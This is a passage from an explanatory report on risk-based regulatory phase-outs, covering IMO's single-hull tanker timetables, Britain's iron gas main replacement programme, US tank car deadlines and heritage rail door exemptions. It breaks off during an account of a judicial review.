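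- Category 3: smaller tankers, down to 5,000 tonnes.

Each ship now had to leave service on the anniversary of its delivery in a stated calendar year, starting with the oldest in 2003. The youngest ships lost the most time. The deadline for a Category 2 tanker delivered in 1980 moved from 2010 to 2007, while the deadline for one delivered in 1995 moved from 2025 to 2015.

The revision also introduced the Condition Assessment Scheme, a stricter check on old ships. A Category 1 tanker had to pass it to trade beyond 2005, and a Category 2 tanker to trade beyond 2010. The scheme required the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, to verify that the reported condition of the steel was accurate and that surveyors had done their work properly. IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque* explains that the scheme did not raise the standard of strength set by earlier rules. Given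 what investigators found in the *Erika* case, the verification addressed the cause of that wreck more directly than a second hull would.

The 2001 revision almost certainly came into force on 1 September 2002. The resolution itself gives that date, after a deadline for objections on 1 March that year, and so does the draft from the Council of the European Union. According to MarineLink's *US Embassy in London*, the United States lodged a declaration on 12 February 2002 that the revision would not bind it without its express approval. That timing makes sense only if the deadline for objections was in 2002. Two IMO web pages give 1 September 2003, perhaps because the first ships had to leave service that year.

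### *Prestige*, Europe's ban and the revision of 2003

In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker registered in the Bahamas, broke up off north-west Spain carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. ITOPF puts the spill at 63,000 tonnes. The 15 member states of the European Union proposed a third timetable to IMO in April 2003, with final dates of 2005 for Category 1 and 2010 for the other two categories. They also wanted an immediate ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull ships, and condition assessments for all single-hull tankers from the age of 15.

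IMO's committee discussed the plan in July. *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003), by Steamship Mutual, an insurer owned by shipowners, reported agreement on Category 1 but concern that a 2010 limit would retire ships less than 20 years old. Their owners would lose at least five years of trading compared with the 25-year life that even the least protected ships were allowed in 1992. Some delegates suggested letting such ships run until 2015, or to a set age, if they passed the assessment.

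A week after the meeting, the EU adopted its own regulation, which closely followed its original proposals and left out the suggested extension. From 21 October 2003, no single-hull tanker could carry heavy oil to or from an EU port. MarineLink's *Single-hull Tankers Banned from October 21* (2003) also reported an immediate ban on tankers more than 23 years old.

Two days later IMO's Secretary-General, William O'Neil, criticised the EU for acting alone. According to MarineLink's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003), he argued that shipping is an international business and needs standards that apply everywhere. He was also disappointed that the EU had bypassed IMO, which had responded successfully to the *Erika* and had already arranged a special meeting for December to consider the EU's proposals.

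The EU had a strong position because its ports received about 27 per cent of the world's seaborne crude oil trade in 1998. The United States received another 25 per cent. Ships registered in the EU made up only 15 per cent of tanker tonnage. Once both markets had set their own dates, single-hull tankers would lose access to about half of the crude trade whatever IMO decided. *The Development of the MARPOL and EU Regulations*, a thesis from Göteborg University, describes the episode as a battle over jurisdiction and concludes that IMO adopted the EU's scheme with some exemptions.

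On 4 December 2003, IMO's members agreed to *Resolution MEPC.111(50)*, which took the EU's final dates of 2005 and 2010 but added the extension that the EU had left out. A flag state could let a Category 2 or 3 ship continue until 2015 or until it was 25 years old, whichever came first, if the ship passed the Condition Assessment Scheme. Any other country could refuse to let such a ship into its ports. The revision came into force on 5 April 2005.

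The table gives the dates for ships with neither a double bottom nor double sides.

| Category | 1992 rule | 2001 revision | 2003 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: large, without protected ballast tanks | At age 25, or 30 with extra protection; last ships 2007 or 2012 | 2003 to 2007 | 2005, no extension |
| 2: large, with protected ballast tanks | At age 30; last ships 2026 | 2003 to 2015 | 2005 to 2010, or up to 2015 with the flag state's permission |
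| 3: smaller, from 5,000 tonnes | No date | 2003 to 2015 | 2005 to 2010, or up to 2015 with the flag state's permission |

Under the 2001 revision, flag states could also allow some Category 2 and 3 ships with extra protection to operate until 2017 or until they turned 25, whichever came first. Ships with a full double bottom or double sides could operate until age 25 with permission under both revisions.

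Take a Category 2 crude carrier delivered on 1 June 1988, with neither of those features. Its last trading date under each version would have been:

- 1992 rule: 30 years after delivery, 1 June 2018
- 2001 revision: 1 June 2014, if it passed the condition assessment in order to trade beyond 2010
- 2003 revision, ordinary date: 1 June 2010
- 2003 revision, with permission: the earlier of 1 June 2015 and its 25th anniversary, so 1 June 2013

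With permission, this ship lost only one year under the second revision. If the flag state granted the full extension, Category 2 and 3 ships delivered between 1985 and 1989 lost one year, and those delivered from 1990 onwards lost none, because they could still trade until 2015. Liberia, one of the largest registers, and Japan told IMO in 2005 that they would let qualifying ships operate until the extended deadline, according to MarineLink's *Implementation of MARPOL Regulations 13G and 13H* (2005).

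Under the 2001 rules, a ship had to pass the condition assessment to keep operating until its listed date. Two years later, passing could also allow it to operate beyond that date. The extension restored a case-by-case test within the fixed timetable and left the decision to flag states, some of which the Commission had accused of failing to meet their treaty obligations. As a check on this, port states could refuse entry to ships with extensions, so a ship with Liberia's permission could trade only between countries willing to receive it.

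Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* (2004) reported an estimate by the shipping analyst Magnus Fyhr that about 40 per cent of the world's tanker capacity would still leave the fleet by 2010. The new heavy-oil ban, regulation 13H (now 21), applied to tankers of 5,000 tonnes or more from April 2005 and to those between 600 and 5,000 tonnes from 2008. Fyhr thought it would hit owners of smaller single-hull ships hardest. These ships were too small for the crude trade and unsuitable for clean products such as petrol, so without heavy oil many would have no work.

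### Whether the dates could have stopped either ship

The timetable in force in December 1999 would probably not have kept the *Erika* in port. The ship was about 25 years old, at or near the first age limit, but an owner could extend that limit to 30 years by loading less oil. The lighter load protected against oil escaping through a hole in the bottom but did not strengthen a weak structure.

When the *Prestige* broke up, the 2001 revision had been in force for ten weeks, but its earliest retirement deadline was in 2003. The European Parliament's *Sea pollution* reports that the Commission nevertheless maintained that the ship would have been out of action if existing EU measures had been fully implemented. Since the EU's tanker timetable used the same dates as IMO's, this claim must rest on the other measures adopted after the *Erika*, such as stricter port inspections and a blacklist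 of substandard ships.

The heavy-oil ban matched the two wrecks more closely than any other measure agreed by the end of 2003, because both ships were old and carried heavy fuel oil. The Commission had explained in 2000 that traders regularly put heavy oil in tankers near the end of their working lives because it is less likely to catch fire than petrol or kerosene, even though it pollutes far more when it spills. A ban on that cargo could start much sooner than a ban on all single-hull tankers, because it affected only about 177 ships.

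A new double-hull tanker in the *Erika*'s place would have been safer mainly because it was new. Regulation 13G removed the oldest tankers because they happened to have single hulls, and the same rules set no age limit for the double-hull tankers that replaced them.

### How much of the fall in spills came from double hulls

Large spills have become much rarer since the 1970s, according to ITOPF's figures:

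| Period | Spills over 700 tonnes, average a year | Total oil lost in spills of 7 tonnes or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 3,195,000 tonnes |
| 1980s | 9.4 | 1,175,000 tonnes |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 1,134,000 tonnes |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 196,000 tonnes |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 164,000 tonnes |
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.3 | 42,000 tonnes |

Most of the improvement came too early for double hulls to explain it. The average number of large spills a year fell by 22.7 between the 1970s and the 2010s, and about three-quarters of that fall (16.8) had happened by the 1990s. Double-hull ships made up only 4 per cent of the world's tankers in 1990 and 10 per cent in 1994. The American study also found that double hulls did not explain a drop in spills in US waters between 1991 and 1995. The first compulsory retirements there did not come until 1995, so the committee attributed the drop to heavier liability, more careful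 owners and better inspections.

The causes of the later fall are harder to separate. The amount of oil lost dropped by 83 per cent between the 1990s and the 2000s, as double hulls spread. But a few disasters dominate these totals, with ten spills accounting for 73 per cent of the oil lost in the 1990s. IMO also introduced tougher inspections of tankers over five years old in 1995 and compulsory safety management systems in 1998, and from 2002 it began requiring ships to broadcast their identity and position automatically.

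Groundings caused 30 per cent of spills in the 1970s but only 8 per cent since 2010. This is consistent with second hulls keeping oil in, although better navigation would have the same effect. Hull failures also fell sharply as a share of spills after the 1990s. A second hull does little to contain the oil in those accidents, so the likelier explanations are better inspections and the scrapping of old ships, which the timetable hastened.

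The best direct evidence comes from a comparison of individual accidents by Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*. They studied pollution incidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, using tobit regression, a statistical method for data with many values at a limit, such as zero for accidents that spill no oil. On average, a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents and 20 per cent in barge accidents. This strongly supports the engineering argument. However, the study measures how much oil escapes once an accident has happened, so it cannot show how many accidents the timetable prevented by retiring old ships. Double-hull tankers of that period were also mostly newer, so the hull's effect is hard to isolate completely.

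### What the second hull cost

The American study estimated that a double-hull tanker cost 9 to 17 per cent more to build than a single-hull one, and 5 to 13 per cent more to run. Replacing the whole single-hull fleet with double-hull ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than replacing it with new single-hull ships. The difference came to about 10 cents a barrel, or between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the delivered cost of oil.

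Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics Of Double-Hulled Tankers*, compared the cost of the American double-hull requirement with the value of the spills it would prevent. In their most probable case, the benefits were 20 per cent of the costs. The benefits were still less than half the costs when they assumed that double hulls would prevent every spill from collisions and groundings, and that each gallon kept from spilling would have done as much damage as a gallon from the *Exxon Valdez*. Evans's figure for Britain's automatic train braking system, 18 pence of safety benefit for every pound spent, is close to their 20 per cent.

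A rough calculation with worldwide figures gives a similar answer. Spain's government initially expected clean-up and emergency work for the *Prestige* to cost €150 million to €200 million, at a time when a euro was worth about a dollar.

- extra cost of double hulls: $30 billion ÷ 20 years = $1.5 billion a year
- clean-up cost per tonne: €150–200 million ÷ 63,000 tonnes = about €2,400 to €3,200
- oil lost in the 1990s: about 113,000 tonnes a year
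- clean-up saved if none of it had spilled: about €270 million to €360 million a year

This would cover about a fifth of the extra cost. The estimate leaves out harm to fishing, tourism and wildlife, which could be much larger than the clean-up bill, but it also assumes that double hulls would prevent every spill and that every tonne would need cleaning up, though the second-largest spill on ITOPF's list, 260,000 tonnes in 1991, happened 700 nautical miles off Angola.

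Both calculations concern double hulls in general. Shortening the timetable added another cost, because owners had to replace ships that could still have earned money, but it also brought forward whatever benefit the new hulls provided. Brown and Savage published before the *Erika* sank, so their result cannot show whether the two revisions were worthwhile.

### Single-hull and ageing tankers today

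IMO's page on the phase-out gives an industry estimate of 820 single-hull tankers in November 2009, just before the main end date. About 90 of them were very large crude carriers (200,000 tonnes or more). The last extensions for ordinary single-hull ships expired in 2015. Ships with a double bottom or double sides could operate until they were 25 years old. The last of these entered service before July 1996, so all of them had reached the age limit by July 2021.

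In 2025 and 2026, no tanker of 5,000 tonnes or more could lawfully carry oil under MARPOL without a double hull or an accepted equivalent. Smaller single-hull tankers can still carry lighter oils, because regulation 13G never covered them. Governments may also exempt single-hull ships that stay in one country's waters from the separate heavy-oil ban, and that exemption has no end date.

The first double-hull tankers delivered under the compulsory rule are now reaching 30 years old, the age at which the 1992 timetable would have retired even the better-protected single-hull ships. ITOPF recorded six large spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, and three in 2025. Numbers this small vary a good deal by chance, and ITOPF considers the overall level stable. But MARPOL sets no retirement date for double-hull tankers, so keeping unsound ones out of service again depends on inspectors finding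 the corrosion.

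## Replacing a large stock in order of risk: iron gas mains and rail tank cars

Most of Britain's old gas pipes lie under roads and pavements, so they are harder to inspect for corrosion than an old tanker. In 2001 an estimated 91,000 kilometres of iron gas main ran within 30 metres of a building. That was too much to replace in a few years, just as shipyards could not replace every single-hull tanker at once, so HSE set a 30-year programme. Over such a long period, the order of replacement matters as much as the final date, because a dangerous pipe can stay in use for decades if the operator leaves it until last. The US Congress faced a similar problem with railway tank cars and set deadlines mainly according to what the cars carried.

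### How a cracked pipe causes an explosion

In the late 1960s about 80 per cent of Britain's gas distribution network was cast iron, which is brittle. A buried cast-iron pipe can snap when the ground moves, heavy traffic passes over it or the weather turns very cold. The main account of the danger is *HSE/Ofgem* (2011), a ten-year review of the replacement programme that HSE and the energy regulator, Ofgem, commissioned from the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA). HSE published it as research report RR888.

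A fracture can suddenly release a large volume of gas. Much of it escapes into the air if the soil above the pipe is open. If paving or frozen ground blocks it, the gas is more likely to travel sideways into a building, especially one with a cellar. It can then reach an explosive concentration before anyone smells it. Wales & West Utilities, which runs local gas networks, notes in its *Mandatory Distribution Mains Replacement Programme* that switching on a light can be enough to ignite the gas. Corrosion usually causes a slower leak, but ductile iron, a different type of iron pipe, can corrode and then release gas suddenly, particularly at medium pressure.

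Between 1990 and 2001, pipe failures on the network caused 56 incidents (gas escapes that led to death, injury or damage to buildings), in which 14 people died. Fractured cast-iron mains caused 45 of these incidents, and 41 of those involved pipes less than 12 inches in diameter.

### Why HSE chose 30 years

Gas companies had been replacing iron mains since the 1970s, but in the five years before 2002 they averaged only about 1,840 kilometres a year. At that pace, according to CEPA, the pipes near buildings would have lasted another 51 years. HSE compared three faster programmes:

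| Time to remove the pipes | Average length a year | Highest length in any year | Total cost (present value, 2001 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 3,640 km | 4,300 km | £7.3 billion |
| 30 years | 3,033 km | 3,580 km | £6.5 billion |
| 35 years | 2,600 km | 2,650 km | £5.8 billion |

HSE considered 35 years the slowest programme that would satisfy the law. It rejected 25 years because that would have meant replacing 4,300 kilometres in a year, which the industry had never done, and because the public might not have tolerated the roadworks. It thought the 30-year programme was the fastest practicable one.

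The risk to any one person did not justify this pace. A later public inquiry put the chance of dying in a gas main incident at about one in 10 million a year, a tenth of the level HSE treats as close to negligible. HSE acted because of societal concern, after explosions in places such as Larkhall and Batley had each killed several people. It also feared that large parts of the network might wear out together over the next 20 to 30 years, forcing the operator to replace them in a rush, which would be expensive, disruptive and dangerous.

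HSE's own estimate shows how much extra it was willing to spend. The calculation below takes its figures for choosing 30 years over 35, and adds the average number of deaths per incident between 1990 and 2001:

- extra cost: £650 million
- incidents prevented: about 4
- cost per incident prevented: £650 million ÷ 4 = about £160 million
- deaths per incident: 14 ÷ 56 = 0.25
- cost per death prevented: £160 million ÷ 0.25 = about £650 million

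That was about 650 times the official value of preventing a fatality, yet HSE judged the 30-year programme consistent with the test of reasonable practicability. The estimate leaves out injuries, damage, repair costs and leaked gas, but these would have to be enormous to close the gap. Ofgem let the companies recover the cost of replacement from gas customers, half in the year they spent it and the rest over 45 years.

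### Scoring and ranking the pipes

The companies use a computer model, the Mains Risk Prioritisation System, to give each pipe a score. HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024), research report RR1216, explains that the score estimates the number of explosions per kilometre of pipe per year. For cast iron, the model in effect multiplies three numbers:

- fractures per kilometre a year, estimated from the pipe's own history, fractures in other pipes within 50 metres, and its diameter
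- the share of fractures that send gas into a building, which depends on the distance to nearby buildings, their cellars, the amount of open ground, and whether gas from this pipe has got into a building before
- the share of those escapes that cause an explosion, which depends on the gas pressure and, again, on cellars

Suppose one pipe fractures 0.2 times per kilometre a year beside a terrace with cellars, where one fracture in 20 sends gas indoors. Another fractures twice as often, but it runs beside a wide verge and only one fracture in 100 sends gas indoors. If one in 100 of these indoor escapes explodes, the scores are:

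- beside the terrace: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- beside the verge: 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00004

With these invented numbers, the operator might replace the sounder pipe first, because the ranking combines a pipe's condition with the harm it could do where it lies.

HSE's researchers tested the model against later events. In 2022/23, the highest-scoring fifth of small iron pipes, by length, accounted for 61 per cent of the cases in which gas entered a building. A random fifth would account for about 20 per cent. The model was much worse at predicting pipe failures in general, with only 30 per cent of them in the top fifth.

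Replacing pipes strictly in order of risk would be inefficient even with a perfect ranking, because crews would keep returning to the same streets. Transco, which then owned the whole network, proposed taking 20 per cent of each year's work from the pipes with the highest scores, 70 per cent from the next group and 10 per cent from the rest. HSE agreed on condition that Transco removed as much risk as strict ranking would have, so Transco had to replace 10 per cent more pipe.

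HSE set a separate deadline for the most worrying group of mains instead of relying on the ranking. It gave Transco until 30 April 2003 to remove all medium-pressure ductile iron mains within 30 metres of property, which came to more than 2,800 kilometres. If a company finds any more, it must remove them within 12 months.

### How regulation 13A enforces the programme

Regulation 13 of the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 requires operators to keep their pipelines in good repair. The duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, so a fractured main can put an operator in breach however carefully it managed the pipe. With tens of thousands of kilometres of ageing iron, no operator could be sure of complying everywhere.

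In November 2003 the government added regulation 13A. It gives the operator of a failed iron pipe a defence if the pipe was in a decommissioning programme that HSE has approved and the operator has followed the programme. A decommissioned iron pipe no longer carries gas itself, but the operator can leave it in the ground and push a plastic pipe through it.

The ban on slam-door trains required nothing of operators until its first date arrived, whereas a gas company has to keep replacing pipes to keep its legal defence. HSE at first approved programmes for a year at a time, and later for up to eight years so that a company that fell behind in one year could catch up in another. The defence covers only a breach of regulation 13, and the company still has its general duty to protect the public so far as is reasonably practicable.

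### The ten-year review and the end of a single date

Iron mains caused an average of four incidents a year in the 12 years before the programme began, and 2.2 a year after it began. CEPA could not tell how much of this improvement came from replacing pipes, because people had also begun to report leaks sooner and homes probably had fewer sources of ignition, such as pilot lights.

CEPA preferred to judge the programme by how often gas entered buildings, because replacing pipes affects that more than it affects whether the gas ignites. Companies reported 1,136 cases in 2003 and 652 in 2009, a fall of 43 per cent. But two-thirds of the fall came from one company, SGN. Its reported cases dropped from 358 to 32, and in one year it reported none. CEPA warned that some of the companies' data were incomplete or incorrect. Without SGN, the fall was 20 per cent, and companies had by then removed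 about a fifth of the pipes near buildings. If they had removed the most dangerous fifth, the number of cases should have fallen by more than a fifth, unless the remaining pipes were getting worse.

CEPA concluded that the programme had been "extremely expensive, given the number of lives potentially saved from it". It expected most of the future benefits to come from cheaper maintenance and less leakage of methane, a greenhouse gas. It also found that concentrating on small pipes could save a lot of money, no matter how fast it assumed the network was deteriorating.

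HSE accepted much of this. From April 2013, HSE's *Enforcement Policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2013* divided the iron pipes near buildings into three tiers and kept the fixed date only for the smallest:

| Tier | Diameter | Share of iron pipes near buildings | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 inches or less | About 80% | Remove all by the end of 2032 |
| 2 | Between 8 and 18 inches | About 15% | Act on pipes above a risk threshold; remove others if a cost-benefit analysis agreed with Ofgem supports it |
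| 3 | 18 inches or more | About 5% | Monitor; remove if a cost-benefit analysis agreed with Ofgem supports it |

Companies still had to remove any pipe that had deteriorated beyond safe repair. In Tier 1, a fifth of the replacement work had to be on the pipes with the highest scores. The successor policy, HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2021 to 2026*, dropped that quota because companies had already removed the worst pipes, and the rest had such similar scores that choosing between them made little difference to safety.

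### What happened with and without a date

The split created a rough comparison between pipes with a deadline and pipes without one. HSE's researchers had figures by tier for every company except Wales & West Utilities. Between March 2014 and March 2023, the length of Tier 1 pipe fell 49 per cent, from 52,559 to 27,056 kilometres, while Tier 2 fell 9 per cent, from 9,507 to 8,613 kilometres. HSE intended a difference because it considered the larger pipes less dangerous, and those pipes also cost more to replace. Even so, the companies replaced little pipe beyond what the deadline required.

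The Tier 1 companies were also roughly on schedule. They had removed about 2,800 kilometres a year and needed to keep almost exactly that pace to remove the rest by the end of 2032. The pace they actually needed was lower, because the totals include some pipes that can stay because they are more than 30 metres from a building.

The safety results were less encouraging. Once the companies had removed half the Tier 1 pipe, fractures and corrosion failures had fallen in total but risen slightly per kilometre of remaining pipe. The rate of gas entering buildings, per kilometre, showed no clear change. If the companies were removing the worst pipes first, both rates should have fallen. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had chosen the wrong pipes or the remaining iron was deteriorating as fast as the worst of it was being removed. Deterioration seems the more likely explanation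 for Tier 1, because the scores did predict where gas would get indoors.

They found a serious fault in the Tier 2 threshold, which companies set at a one-in-a-million chance of death a year for an individual resident. The companies' method assumed that an explosion would affect only one building, so doubling the number of homes along a stretch of pipe halved each resident's calculated risk, although an explosion was just as likely. The method also considered each pipe separately, even where several ran under the same street.

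In 2020 the companies recalibrated the model, which had been predicting about ten times too many incidents. The scores fell, but the thresholds mostly stayed the same. SGN had 27 kilometres of Tier 2 pipe above the threshold in 2017/18 and none in 2022/23, so the policy required no action on its other 2,099 kilometres. In one of SGN's areas, a small pipe with a score of 40.1 had to be taken out of service by 2026, while a larger pipe with a score of 231 could stay in use indefinitely. The correction was reasonable, but it showed how much the larger pipes' treatment depended on a calculation by the company that would have to pay to replace them.

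### The policy for 2026 to 2031

HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* keeps the three tiers and the 2032 date. Companies still set their own Tier 2 thresholds but must now show how they have dealt with the researchers' criticisms, including the combined risk from several pipes.

The biggest change is in monitoring, which previously covered only Tier 3 and the Tier 2 pipes above the threshold. HSE now expects companies to extend it in stages to all iron pipes, including those more than 30 metres from buildings, and to use more sensitive leak detectors. One system companies have tested can detect gas at a few parts per billion, whereas their existing vehicle surveys used a threshold of 500 parts per million. Detecting small leaks could therefore give companies an early warning that a pipe is deteriorating.

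HSE can approve programmes up to March 2031, which leaves 21 months before the deadline for any remaining Tier 1 pipe. Wales & West Utilities expected to start the period with 1,968 kilometres of pipe near buildings and planned to remove 1,675 of them, leaving about 290 for the final months. It could remove those at half its earlier pace and still meet the deadline.

The work is becoming more expensive. Northern Gas Networks' *A22.l Mandatory Repex* (2024) put the cost of its compulsory replacements at £644 million for 2026 to 2031, up from £488 million in the previous five years. Wales & West Utilities attributes its own increase partly to higher material prices and to jobs where crews have to dig a trench instead of pushing a new pipe through the old one.

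### American tank cars: dates set by cargo

On 6 July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed. The resulting fire killed 47 people. The runaway had other causes, but the weak tank cars made its consequences worse, as the Mark 1 coaches had at Clapham Junction. The cars were DOT-111s, then the standard North American car for liquids that do not need a pressurised tank. They had fairly thin steel shells, no shields to protect the ends from puncture, and no insulation to slow the heating of the tank in a fire. The valves on top could break off when a car overturned.

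Congress set a timetable in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015. To keep carrying flammable liquids, a car had to meet a new standard, DOT-117, either as a new car or through a retrofit. The dates also distinguished DOT-111s from CPC-1232s, a somewhat stronger type that the industry had introduced in 2011, and allowed more time for some cars with a jacket, an outer steel layer around the tank:

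| Cargo | DOT-111 allowed until | CPC-1232 allowed until |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | January 2018, or March 2018 with a jacket | April 2020, or May 2025 with a jacket |
| Ethanol | May 2023 | July 2023, or May 2025 with a jacket |
| Other flammable liquids in the most dangerous class | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Remaining flammable liquids | May 2029 | May 2029 |

An owner could therefore meet the first deadline without scrapping or rebuilding any cars. A DOT-111 that could no longer carry crude oil could switch to ethanol for five years, then to a less dangerous flammable liquid until 2029, and after that to a cargo outside the ban. The staggered deadlines spread retrofitting over more than a decade. The Act also let the transport secretary extend the last two deadlines by up to two years if workshops could not keep up.

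Owners can switch DOT-111s to other cargo, so a fall in the number carrying oil does not by itself mean that they have replaced or strengthened the cars. A switched car still poses some of the same danger, although a spill of a less flammable liquid should do less harm.

### Ranking by condition or by use

A cargo rule is much easier to enforce than a ranking of gas pipes by risk, because an inspector can read the type of car from the markings on its side and check the cargo against its papers. Ranking pipes depends on records that the gas companies keep themselves, and HSE's researchers estimated that at least 1 per cent of pipes had the wrong material, size or pressure on file. One HSE specialist had seen a survey in which the recorded number of properties on a road halved between one visit and the next.

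The cargo rule is also cruder than the gas model. It treats a sound DOT-111 the same as a badly worn one and ignores whether the car passes through towns or open country. The gas model considers a pipe's surroundings, which matter because the pipe cannot be moved to a safer place or used to carry something else. Where an owner can change how equipment is used, a regulator can ban the most dangerous use within a few years and allow longer for the rest, as the IMO did when it banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil before it retired the ships.

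## How exemptions work: heritage trains after the ban

The owner of an old tank car could switch it to a less dangerous cargo, but a company that sells trips in 1950s carriages has no other use for them. Britain's heritage operators run old carriages, often behind steam locomotives, on the same main lines as ordinary trains. The 1999 bans on Mark 1 vehicles and on hinged doors without central locking also applied to these carriages, but they kept running because the safety regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), can grant exemptions under regulation 6. In 2023 ORR refused to renew the largest operator's door exemption, and the operator challenged the decision in court.

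### What regulation 6 allows

ORR can exempt a person, a railway, a train or a whole class of any of these from any prohibition in the 1999 regulations. It grants exemptions by written certificate, can attach conditions and an end date, and can revoke the certificate in writing at any time. Before granting an exemption, it must consult whoever it thinks appropriate and consider the conditions it proposes, any other law that applies and all the other circumstances. Regulation 6 sets no minimum level of safety for applicants, so ORR could change its policy from lenient to strict without a change in the law.

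The ban applies to whoever controls the track as well as to the train operator, so both need an exemption. The Office of Rail and Road's *Certificate of Exemption* (2023) gave Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, separate permission to let one company's listed carriages run.

The Office of Rail and Road's *Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (2025) is a typical recent certificate for doors. It let SRPS Railtours, a Scottish operator, use ten carriages built between 1958 and 1963, but only from 7 February to 31 December 2025. The main conditions were:

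- Every hinged door had to be locked out of use or have a secondary lock, such as a bolt, that passengers could not normally operate.
- Trained stewards had to watch the doors and passengers throughout the journey. Each steward could look after one carriage, or the adjoining ends of two.
- The train could not carry more passengers than it had seats.
- The company had to fit central locking according to a plan it had already given ORR, report progress every six months and explain any delay.

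### From ten-year exemptions to exceptional cases

ORR used to be more relaxed about exemptions. It usually required a bolt high on the inside of each door, which staff kept closed whenever the train was away from a station. In 2012 it gave West Coast Railway Company, the largest heritage operator, a ten-year exemption that ran until 31 March 2023.

In July 2014 ORR proposed to abolish the hinged-door ban as part of a government campaign to cut regulation. ORR reasoned that slam doors had gone from commuter trains and were unlikely to return, partly because such trains could hardly meet newer rules on access for disabled people. About 350 heritage vehicles were then available for main-line use under exemptions, and applying for exemptions was a burden, especially when several companies used the same carriage. Under the proposal, a Mark 1 carriage with secondary door locks and certain crash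 protection could have run without an individual exemption, and bolts would have become a permanent alternative to central locking.

The proposal did not become law. In August 2016 a passenger on the Gatwick Express leaned out of a droplight, a window that slides down inside the door, and died after hitting a signal gantry. In December 2018 a passenger on a Great Western high-speed train leaned out of a droplight and died after hitting a branch. In response, ORR looked again at the remaining trains with hinged doors.

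The two deaths are weak evidence for central locking, because a locked door can still have an open window. The second passenger was probably on a train that already had central locking, since engineers had fitted it to all InterCity trains in the 1990s. Central locking still gives passengers less reason to lean out when staff control the doors, because passengers on most old coaches open the door by reaching through the window to the outside handle.

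In May 2019 the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) wrote to heritage operators that it would issue no more door exemptions after 31 March 2023. Its *Guide to Operation of Mark 1 type and hinged door rolling stock* (2021) set out a less strict formal policy. ORR would consider each application on its merits but expected to grant one only in exceptional circumstances, for example if an operator had an equally safe alternative or could not finish fitting central locking in time.

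To count as equally safe, an alternative had to be an engineering solution that did not rely on someone locking each door individually, so a bolt slid by a steward did not qualify. The operator also had to support the alternative with a quantified risk assessment, which estimates in numbers how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do.

The 2021 guide calls bolts an interim arrangement that gave operators time to install central locking. That is hard to reconcile with the 2014 proposal, which would have accepted bolts indefinitely. ORR's better argument was that central locking had improved since the late 1990s and could now be fitted to old carriages without spoiling their appearance.

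ORR remained more flexible about crash strength. It still considers exemptions for Mark 1 carriages that have crash pillars at their ends and couplings designed to stop one carriage from riding up over another. But inspectors found some of these structures poorly maintained, so operators must now keep inspection and maintenance records, with photographs where appropriate.

### Stewards with bolts or central locking

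West Coast runs the Jacobite, a steam service between Fort William and Mallaig that many passengers know as the Hogwarts Express from the Harry Potter films. The company applied for a new exemption in April 2021. It argued that trained stewards, not passengers, worked the doors, and that signs and announcements warned people of the danger. It called the remaining risk "vanishingly small" and said central locking could trap passengers after a crash or fire.

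ORR objected that each bolt worked only if a steward remembered to close it and resisted pressure to open it. Central locking has lights outside each carriage that show the guard whether the doors are locked, whereas with bolts the guard has to assume that the stewards have done their job.

Two incidents supported ORR's case. On 2 October 2020, a West Coast train left York with a door open. ORR said that central locking would have detected the open door, and that the guard would have had to deal with it before the train could leave. On 18 June 2022, a door opened as a train was leaving Reading, and platform staff caught a passenger who got off while it was moving. A bolt under a steward's control had failed to keep the door shut, but accounts differ on how. The judge, Thornton, describes the passenger as overpowering the steward, while ORR's letter says that the steward released the lock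 and opened the door, against their training.

ORR also found West Coast's risk assessment inadequate. The company had scored the likelihood and severity of each hazard on a five-point scale, then lowered the severity score to reflect its precautions. ORR replied that a steward might make a fall from a train less likely but would not make it less harmful. It wanted an estimate of deaths and injuries, and evidence that the company regularly checked its stewards' competence. It also refused to count the British Transport Police as a safety measure, because West Coast could not guarantee that officers would be there.

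ORR refused the application in January 2023 and confirmed its decision in March.

### Why the challenge failed

West Coast applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. It was not Thornton's job to settle the engineering dispute, and she gave ORR considerable latitude because it was the specialist regulator. In December 2023 she rejected all five of the company's grounds.

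West Coast first argued that ORR had misread the regulations. It said the ban was aimed at doors operated by passengers, and cited ORR's 2014 description of it as a measure designed for commuter trains. Thornton held that the purpose must come from the regulations themselves. They cover hinged doors that passengers use to get on and off, and West Coast's passengers used such doors no matter who opened them. The company also accused ORR of treating the regulations as a deadline for every operator, and of using the door ban to control windows. Thornton found no evidence of either.

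West Coast's second ground was that ORR had applied its policy automatically instead of considering the application. The law lets a public body have a policy almost as firm as a rule, as long as it does not "shut its ears" to someone asking for an exception. The complaint had some force, given the 2019 letter and a test of equivalence that bolts could not pass. But the policy did not limit exceptional circumstances to its two examples, and ORR had discussed the company's operations in detail in its letters. West Coast had also threatened in 2020 to challenge the policy itself, then dropped the matter.

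The third ground was that ORR had ignored relevant facts, including the type of passengers West Coast carried, the danger of trapping them and the £19.3 million a year that the Jacobite reportedly brought to the Scottish economy. Thornton answered that the company had put these points to ORR, so ORR knew about them. The application had failed mainly because West Coast had not supplied the safety evidence ORR repeatedly requested.

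The fourth ground concerned property. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to control how people use their possessions, but the government must strike a fair balance between their rights and the public interest. West Coast said installing central locking would cost about £7 million, seven times its average annual profit, and could destroy the business. On this ground, Thornton had to weigh the effects herself. She considered central locking safer as a matter of common sense, and noted that smaller competitors had already paid for it. ORR was also willing to allow time for the work.

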